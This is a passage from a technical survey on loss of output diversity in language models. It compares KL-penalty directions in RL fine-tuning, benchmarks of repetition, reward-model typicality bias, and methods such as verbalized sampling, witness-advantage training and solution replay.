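Kruszewski and colleagues suggest a different test, in which α starts low and rises gradually during training. If the final model kept more variety than one trained with a high α throughout, the path of training would matter. If it kept no more, the loss of variety would more likely reflect the best solution available to a model of limited capacity.

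### Evidence for a forward-KL penalty

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, apply a similar idea to the penalty in reward training. Before training, they sample eight answers to each problem from the original model and set aside the problems it nearly always solves. The model then trains on reward alone for the other problems, while for those set aside it trains to keep giving the original model's correct answers, using forward KL or JS. With forward KL, this amounts to ordinary supervised training on the model's own old answers, which Li and colleagues compare to rehearsal.

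They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama to write database queries for a benchmark called Bird, then tested it on Bird, on a second set of queries called Spider, and on mathematics, which was not part of the training. The mathematics column averages pass@k over six tests, with k between 8 and 64.

| Method | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
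| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL performed similarly. Forward KL did better on Spider, and its advantage was largest in mathematics, where the reverse-KL model did worse than one trained with no penalty. Forward KL also beat reverse KL when Li and colleagues trained on mathematics directly. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average pass@k was 70.4 for forward KL, 70.7 for JS, 68.0 for reverse KL and 65.4 for the base model. They also tested a model built to write queries in five styles. After training with reverse KL, most of its outputs had a single style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mixture.

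These gaps are large, but the runs differed in more than the divergence. The reverse-KL run applied its penalty to every problem, including the hard ones, and measured it on fresh samples. The forward-KL run penalised changes only on problems the model had already mastered, and used stored samples from the original model. The amount of rehearsal also affects the results. When Li and colleagues applied the JS version to all the training data, pass@16 rose to 76.6 on Bird and 90.3 on Spider, but greedy accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4, below GRPO's.

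The reverse-KL baseline used by Li and colleagues may also be mislabelled. They say it follows the standard GRPO implementation. GRPO's published description puts the K3 estimator in the loss, and Tang and Munos showed that the resulting gradient on each token is that of a forward-KL penalty. If the baseline does the same, the experiment would compare two ways of estimating a forward KL, differing mainly in where the samples come from.

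### Evidence for a reverse-KL penalty

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, find the opposite. As noted earlier, a penalty summed over separate tokens in the loss ignores an early token's effect on later ones. Their method, FRPO, therefore charges each token for the cost of everything after it too. It computes GRPO's advantage as usual and then subtracts from each token's advantage

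β × Σ ln [ g(token) / p_ref(token) ]

where the sum runs from that token to the end of the output. The order matters because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. Subtracting the penalty from the reward first would alter that division, and in these experiments training collapsed when they did so.

To compare the two directions, they trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters using the K3 estimator of each. The table gives pass@16.

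| Penalty | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 75.6 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 70.6 | 53.1 | 46.4 |
| Reverse KL | 84.8 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 79.2 | 58.6 | 48.0 |

Reverse KL scores best on five of the six tests. Yao and colleagues suspect that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. But the result is less stable than it looks. K3 is never negative, so the penalty summed over later tokens always pushes in the same direction. When Yao and colleagues subtracted a rough baseline from both penalties to correct for this, reverse KL's score on MATH500 fell to 68.3 and it led on only four tests. They also tested only up to 16 attempts, while the losses in the Lean experiment were clearest at 256.

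The two studies may disagree because they sample from different models. A forward-KL penalty can only preserve outputs that appear in its samples. Yao and colleagues estimate forward KL from the current generator's outputs. If the generator has almost stopped producing reply D, those samples almost never include D, so the penalty can rarely restore it. Li and colleagues sample from the original model, which keeps producing D one time in twenty however far the generator has drifted.

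Where the penalty enters the calculation can matter as much as its direction. On a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, FRPO scored 63.9% pass@16 on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3% for GRPO with the usual penalty in the loss, and it also scored higher on the other five tests. On a model with 4 billion parameters, GRPO with the usual penalty scored higher on four of the six tests, though by less than half a point on two of them.

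### Forgetting during training

Research on forgetting suggests that minimising forward KL does not always preserve a model's existing behaviour. Ordinary supervised training minimises forward KL to the distribution of its training examples, which may be far from what the model previously wrote. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reward training on a model's own samples causes less forgetting than supervised training that reaches similar performance on the new task. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, and attribute the difference mainly to the use of the model's own samples.

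The four replies show how the gap can arise. If every example in supervised training is reply D, the model ends at a divergence of 3.00 from the reference model. Reward training with a yes/no check starts from what the model already produces, so even if the model collapses completely onto B, it ends at 1.20.

Reinforcement learning can cause a lot of forgetting even when it causes less than supervised training. The Llama model that Li and colleagues trained on database queries with GRPO lost eight points in mathematics. Their rehearsal method is supervised, but it trains on the original model's answers, which pulls the model back towards its old distribution.

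## When users want one output and when they want a range

A programmer who needs one working database query loses nothing when a model stops writing the alternatives, but someone collecting café names loses useful options. When the acceptability formula rates single outputs, it makes an output that is twice as acceptable appear twice as often, whether the user wants one output or several.

To test that rule, suppose exactly one of replies B, C and D solves a user's problem, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the user can recognise the one that works. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

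| How the replies are chosen | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Independent draws from the filtered target | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Independent draws in the best proportions | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Different replies, likeliest first | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The filtered target samples each reply in proportion to its chance of being right, which is never the best choice in this example. The best mix depends on the number of attempts. For one attempt, it is best to give B every time. For two, the best mix is two thirds B, one third C and no D. For ten, it is 39% B, 35% C and 26% D, which is fairly close to equal. Proportional sampling is a reasonable compromise if nobody knows how many attempts the user will make, but nothing else in this example supports it.

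The last row does best because it never repeats a reply. Two independent draws from the filtered target give the same reply 46% of the time, since both are B with probability 0.36, both C with probability 0.09 and both D with probability 0.01. If the three replies were equally likely, two draws would still be the same a third of the time. A generator that matches its target perfectly can therefore still return a poor set of replies.

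Welleck and colleagues' definition of acceptability can capture a preference for variety because it assigns ratings to sets of outputs. If a user rates every pair of different acceptable replies at 1 and every repeated pair at 0, a generator that samples pairs in proportion to those ratings always produces two different replies. Most of the methods in earlier sections rate or sample one output at a time, so they can't represent this preference.

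### Matching the objective to the use

When the user will read one answer and act on it, maximising the score is the right aim, provided the score is accurate. Variety is useful to this user only as a sign of how uncertain the model is.

If a program or a person will check several attempts, only the chance that at least one succeeds matters, so pass@k is the natural objective. Failed attempts use computing time but do no other harm, so it can be worth including an approach that will probably fail.

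A list of ideas is different because the user reads every item. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, score such lists with a simple model of a reader. After each reply, the reader asks for another with probability p, called patience. A reply that adds nothing to the earlier ones is worth zero. With uᵢ as the quality of reply i, the score for k replies is

utility = [(1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ)] × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × (uᵢ if reply i is new, otherwise 0)

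Suppose B, C and D each have a quality of 10 and patience is 0.8. Over two replies, always returning B scores 5.6, sampling from the filtered target averages 8.0, and returning two different replies scores 10. If patience is zero, all three methods score 10 because only the first reply counts.

In the fourth use, the user wants a faithful sample, such as a simulated survey, a synthetic dataset or a roll of a die. If 30% of a population would answer yes, 30% of the simulated respondents should too. Proportional sampling is correct here because the target is a set of frequencies. No individual answer is better than another, and a developer can judge only the whole sample.

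Some requests fit more than one of these descriptions. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues give the example of asking for the best car to buy in 2023. A group of people would name many cars, but one person would probably give the same answer every time, so repetition by a model is not always a fault. The researchers leave open whether a model should imitate the person or the group, and call for studies of what users want.

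### How much current models repeat themselves

*NoveltyBench* tests 20 models on 1,100 requests that invite varied answers. Most of the requests come from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered each request ten times at a temperature of 1, and a trained classifier counted the distinct answers, treating two as the same if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs, so the counts are approximate.

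On average, GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct answers in ten responses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Smaller models often gave more, and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave 6.7. But that model scored lower on utility than GPT-4o (2.8 against 3.3 out of 10) because many of its answers were poor.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, also looked for repetition between models. They gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, drew 50 responses to each request from each model, and measured the similarity of the responses' embeddings. Within a model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of the Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

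These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues compared them with responses to unrelated requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2, though they now describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compares responses to the same request that express different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a decoding method meant to add variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

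The critique also re-examined the original paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of responses, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in responses from 43 of the original study's models, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving, alongside many other rare images. These responses don't form two main clusters, but they are hardly more varied. Nobody has collected a reliable set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

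Newer models also repeat themselves on tasks where a program can identify distinct solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) introduces ModeBench, a set of problems with several valid solutions each, such as ways of colouring a graph. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, solved every problem in one set of 128 colouring problems on all eight attempts. But its eight answers to each problem included an average of only 1.16 different colourings, and 95% of pairs of correct answers were the same, compared with 46% for the filtered target. Even 512 attempts at the Python problems found less than 2% of the possible solutions.

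Raising the temperature makes outputs more varied, but it also makes bad tokens more likely. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined next-token distributions in 14 models. They found that a few valid tokens held most of the probability, while the rest were mixed with invalid tokens far down the ranking, where no cutoff such as top-k or top-p can separate them. A cutoff strict enough to exclude nearly all invalid tokens also excludes valid ones, and these losses compound with each token. If the cutoff keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of 20 positions, only about 1% of the valid outputs remain reachable. A language model judged which tokens were valid, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the losses compound regardless of the exact rates.

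### Variety among usable outputs

Preference training reduces variety by many measures, but those measures often count outputs that nobody would use. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts only variety among outputs that pass a quality threshold. By that measure, preference-trained models produced more variety than base models or models with only supervised training, even though they often scored lower on measures that ignore quality.

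The four replies show how this can happen. In two draws, the reference model returns an average of 0.89 distinct acceptable replies, because half of its draws are the unacceptable A. A collapsed model that always returns B does slightly better, with one. In ten draws, the reference model averages 2.2, while the collapsed model still returns one. The comparison can reverse as the number of samples grows, much as base models overtake trained ones on pass@k when k is large.

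For the same reason, d'Aliberti and colleagues use how often two *correct* attempts differ as their main measure, rather than the number of distinct correct solutions. That number rises when a model becomes more accurate, even if its correct solutions become more alike. Two correct attempts differ 54% of the time for the filtered target and never for a generator that always returns B. This measure depends only on the mix of correct solutions. A developer choosing between models for a brainstorming tool should probably care more about the quality-threshold measure, which is closer to what a user receives from a fixed number of samples.

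### Raters who prefer familiar text

If people rate familiar wording more highly, a reward model trained on their ratings will too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They model the learned reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p_ref(y)

where α measures the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the tilted target gives

q*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

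Among equally good outputs, the bias therefore has the same effect as power sampling. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and the shares of the equally good replies B, C and D change from 60%, 30% and 10% to 78%, 20% and 2%.

To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of responses from a public dataset, choosing pairs that raters had scored as equally correct. The response with the higher probability under a base model tended to get a higher score for helpfulness, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they are biased towards it, because two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clearer writing may also be more probable.

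The estimate also doesn't show how much narrowing to expect, because it uses log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. If the reward depends on the per-token average, the exponent for outputs of L tokens is 1 + α/(βL). With α at 0.57, β at 0.1 and 100 tokens, the exponent is only 1.06, compared with 6.7 if the same α applied to the total log-probability.

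Their own experiment with Tulu 3, a model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, suggests that preference data is only part of the cause of the loss of diversity. On a poetry task, the base model's diversity score was 45%. It fell to 21% after supervised training and to 11% after preference training, so the larger drop came before the model had trained on any preferences.

Jiang and colleagues found another weakness in learned rewards when they compared reward models' scores with 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses. The correlation was lower among responses that people rated about equally. Some decline is inevitable, since correlations tend to fall when the range of quality is narrow. But the finding still matters for reward training because, when β is small, an accidental difference in reward between two equally good responses can make the model almost always choose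 one over the other.

### Minority preferences

A single reward can also erase a real difference in taste. Suppose again that 75% of users prefer D to B. In the Bradley–Terry model, D's reward is then higher than B's by ln 3. The reference model gives B six times the probability of D, so a KL-penalised generator ends up with odds for D over B of

(1/6) × 3^(1/β)

When β is 1, D gets only 33% of the two replies' combined probability. When β is 0.1, D gets 99.99%, and the reply that a quarter of users prefer almost disappears. Only a β of 0.38 gives D 75%, the share of users who prefer it, and a pair with different reference probabilities would need a different β.

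*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, a 2024 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), calls the extreme case preference collapse. The paper proposes preference matching, which changes the penalty so that the optimal generator reproduces people's choice probabilities. For these two replies, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus with a weight of one achieves this. The optimal probabilities are then proportional to exp(r), so D is three times as likely as B regardless of the reference model.

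But without the reference model, garbled strings can swamp the good replies in open-ended text, as they could with MARA. A practical version has to exclude them, and the paper includes a conditional form of its method for this kind of problem.

The earlier example of split tastes showed that matching the frequencies can also satisfy fewer users than always returning D, while showing both replies satisfies everyone. The model could also ask which kind of reply the user wants, or learn it from earlier conversations, but neither is possible with a reward that depends only on the reply.

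### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest way to avoid repetition is to keep the model's earlier answers in the conversation and ask for a different one each time. When Zhang, Diddee and colleagues did this, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro produced about as many distinct answers as eight human writers. The writers were the researchers themselves, so a broader group would probably have been more varied. Paraphrasing the request or asking for originality in the system prompt helped only slightly.

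Schaeffer and colleagues got a similar result when they reworded prompts, telling 15 recent models to write as a poet with startling imagery. One measure of variety in the embeddings more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Rewording seems to change the language more easily than the ideas.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues go a step further with verbalized sampling. The prompt asks for, say, five responses together with their probabilities. They argue that a collapsed model answers an ordinary request with its single most typical response, while its most typical answer to a request for a distribution is itself varied. Their measured diversity on creative tasks was 1.6 to 2.1 times that of direct requests. Human judges also rated pairs of outputs, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

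| Task | One at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement comes from asking for a list. The probabilities appear to help more with poems and stories.

Asking for probabilities seems to add little for factual lists. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared requests with and without probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all answers covered 90% of the possibilities, and adding probabilities lowered this to 84%. The original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 69%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the plain request covered 89% and the request with probabilities covered 90%.

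Varied lists are also useful for making training data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions each, then trained smaller models on the questions with worked solutions. Without this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% accuracy on three tests. Training on questions from separate requests lowered the average to 30.6%, while questions from plain lists raised it to 34.3% and questions from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%. A question's value as training data apparently depends on the other questions in the set.

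### Sampling from a stated distribution

A survey simulation or a biased coin needs outputs with the right frequencies, not just varied ones. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found that a small model could often describe a distribution correctly without being able to sample from it. When they told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%.

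GRPO looks suitable for correcting this, since it already draws a group of outputs whose frequencies a program can compare with the target. But if every output in the group gets the same score for how well the group matches, subtracting the group's average leaves nothing. Arabi and colleagues therefore score each output separately. If output i states outcome xᵢ, its score is

Aᵢ = 2 × [q(xᵢ) − share of the *other* outputs that state xᵢ]

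An output's witness advantage is twice the difference between its target probability and its share of the other outputs in its group. Suppose the target is 60% B, 30% C and 10% D, and a group of ten contains eight Bs, one C and one D. For each B, seven of the other nine outputs are also B, so it scores 2 × (0.6 − 0.78) = −0.36. The C and the D match none of the other outputs, so they score 0.6 and 0.2. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score as usual, and training makes B rarer and C and D more common.

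On average, training on the scores performs gradient descent on the squared distance between the generator's frequencies and the target's. Subtracting the group average slightly favours repetition, but the effect is negligible with the groups of 64 used in training. Unlike the ratio P(y)/g(y) in the distributional policy gradient, the scores can't become enormous for rare outputs. They also apply to outcomes rather than strings, so the number of ways to write "heads" doesn't matter. The method needs a known target over a finite list of outcomes.

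Arabi and colleagues trained the model on 80 targets from five families of distributions and tested it on five other families. The error in the table is the total variation distance from the target, minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Method | Error on new families | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
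| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The method reduced the error by 36% on new families, and by 79% on the training targets outside one difficult family. The coin's chance of heads fell from 68% to 4%, which is still eight times too high. Supervised training fitted the training targets more closely and did better on new settings of familiar families, but it badly damaged the model's other abilities. Verbalized sampling did poorly because the probabilities the model wrote down were as wrong as its samples. The model's size may be part of the reason, since Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that larger models benefit more from verbalized sampling.

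A simpler version, which ignored the size of each score and recorded only whether an outcome was too common or too rare, worked about as well on most families of distributions. It failed on distributions with many rare outcomes, where its final distance from the target was 0.60 instead of 0.10.

In a separate test by Arabi and colleagues, training on stated survey results from different countries and on draws from urns removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of the same kinds. It also removed 61% to 72% on an unseen task about book preferences, but the MMLU score fell by two points. When the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to infer them, the error still fell by 56% to 69%. This last result is the most useful in practice, because a developer who already knows the probabilities can choose the outcome exactly with an ordinary random number generator and leave only the wording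 to the model.

Developers often have a sample of human answers instead of known probabilities. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) studied ordinary supervised training on such samples. The researchers divided the rate at which two independent answers from a model match by the rate at which two human answers match. For the filtered target, always returning B would give a ratio of 1/0.46 = 2.2. Before training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on social surveys. After training on enough human answers, all four came close to 1.

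Skobelev and colleagues also compared the structure of solutions to programming problems, where the untrained models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Some models were therefore too varied, and training moved the ratios towards 1 from both above and below. They also prove that the gap between the two coincidence rates is at most the square root of the forward KL from the target to the model, so a close enough fit guarantees about the right amount of repetition.

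A ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee that a generator matches the filtered target. A generator that returns B, C and D with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 repeats itself exactly as often as the target, but gives the wrong answer far too often. The ratio is still a useful check on a simulated survey, but the developer also has to compare how often each answer appears with the target.

### Training for several attempts

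Pass@k can be a training objective as well as a test. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p increases pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. In effect, a correct output counts only if the other k − 1 attempts fail. With k at 8, the factor is 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and nearly stops on those the model can already solve, which should reduce the overtraining that Chen, Zheng and colleagues described.

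This objective does not reward finding a second correct solution, however, since every mixture of B, C and D has a perfect pass@k. Pass@k training favours variety only when the model can't predict which approach a problem needs, as in the table at the start of this section. A related method called MaxRL combines the objectives for different values of k. If each has a weight of 1/k, the factors add up to 1/p, the slope of ln p. This gives rarely solved problems a large weight, but it still doesn't favour one correct solution over another.

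D'Aliberti and colleagues used ModeBench to study a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on five kinds of problem with MaxRL, GRPO and Dr. GRPO (a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation). Correct solutions became more alike in 14 of the 15 combinations of training method and problem type. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

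They attribute the loss to the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues analysed. Once a solution becomes rare, the model seldom samples it, so training seldom reinforces it. To counter this, they store one example of each distinct correct solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally, even if the model has found B a thousand times and D only once. They call the combination of MaxRL and this replay Re:Max.

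With the smallest model, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90% compared with Dr. GRPO and had 1.9 times the effective number of distinct solutions. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO gave nearly the same gain in pass@8, so replay accounts for most of it. Replay also adds training updates, which makes the comparison slightly unequal. In a fairer test, both versions replayed the same stored solutions, but one weighted them equally and the other in proportion to how often the model had found them. Overall accuracy was about the same, but equal weighting preserved more variety, so the accuracy gain seems to come from replay and the added variety from equal weighting.

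Replay needs a program that can tell when two solutions differ, and it can't store a solution the model never finds. A KL penalty can preserve only the variety the original model had. Replay gave higher pass@8 than the penalty for the same variety on average across three kinds of problem, but the penalty did better on the two kinds where the original model was already varied.

To see whether the extra solutions were useful, d'Aliberti and colleagues took eight answers from a model and then changed the problem, for example by removing an ingredient from a meal plan. Models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer that still worked. The team also found that different models tended to settle on different solutions, so mixing answers from two of them covered more solutions than either did alone, without any training. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that mixing models would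 help less with open-ended writing, where the models they tested often gave similar answers.
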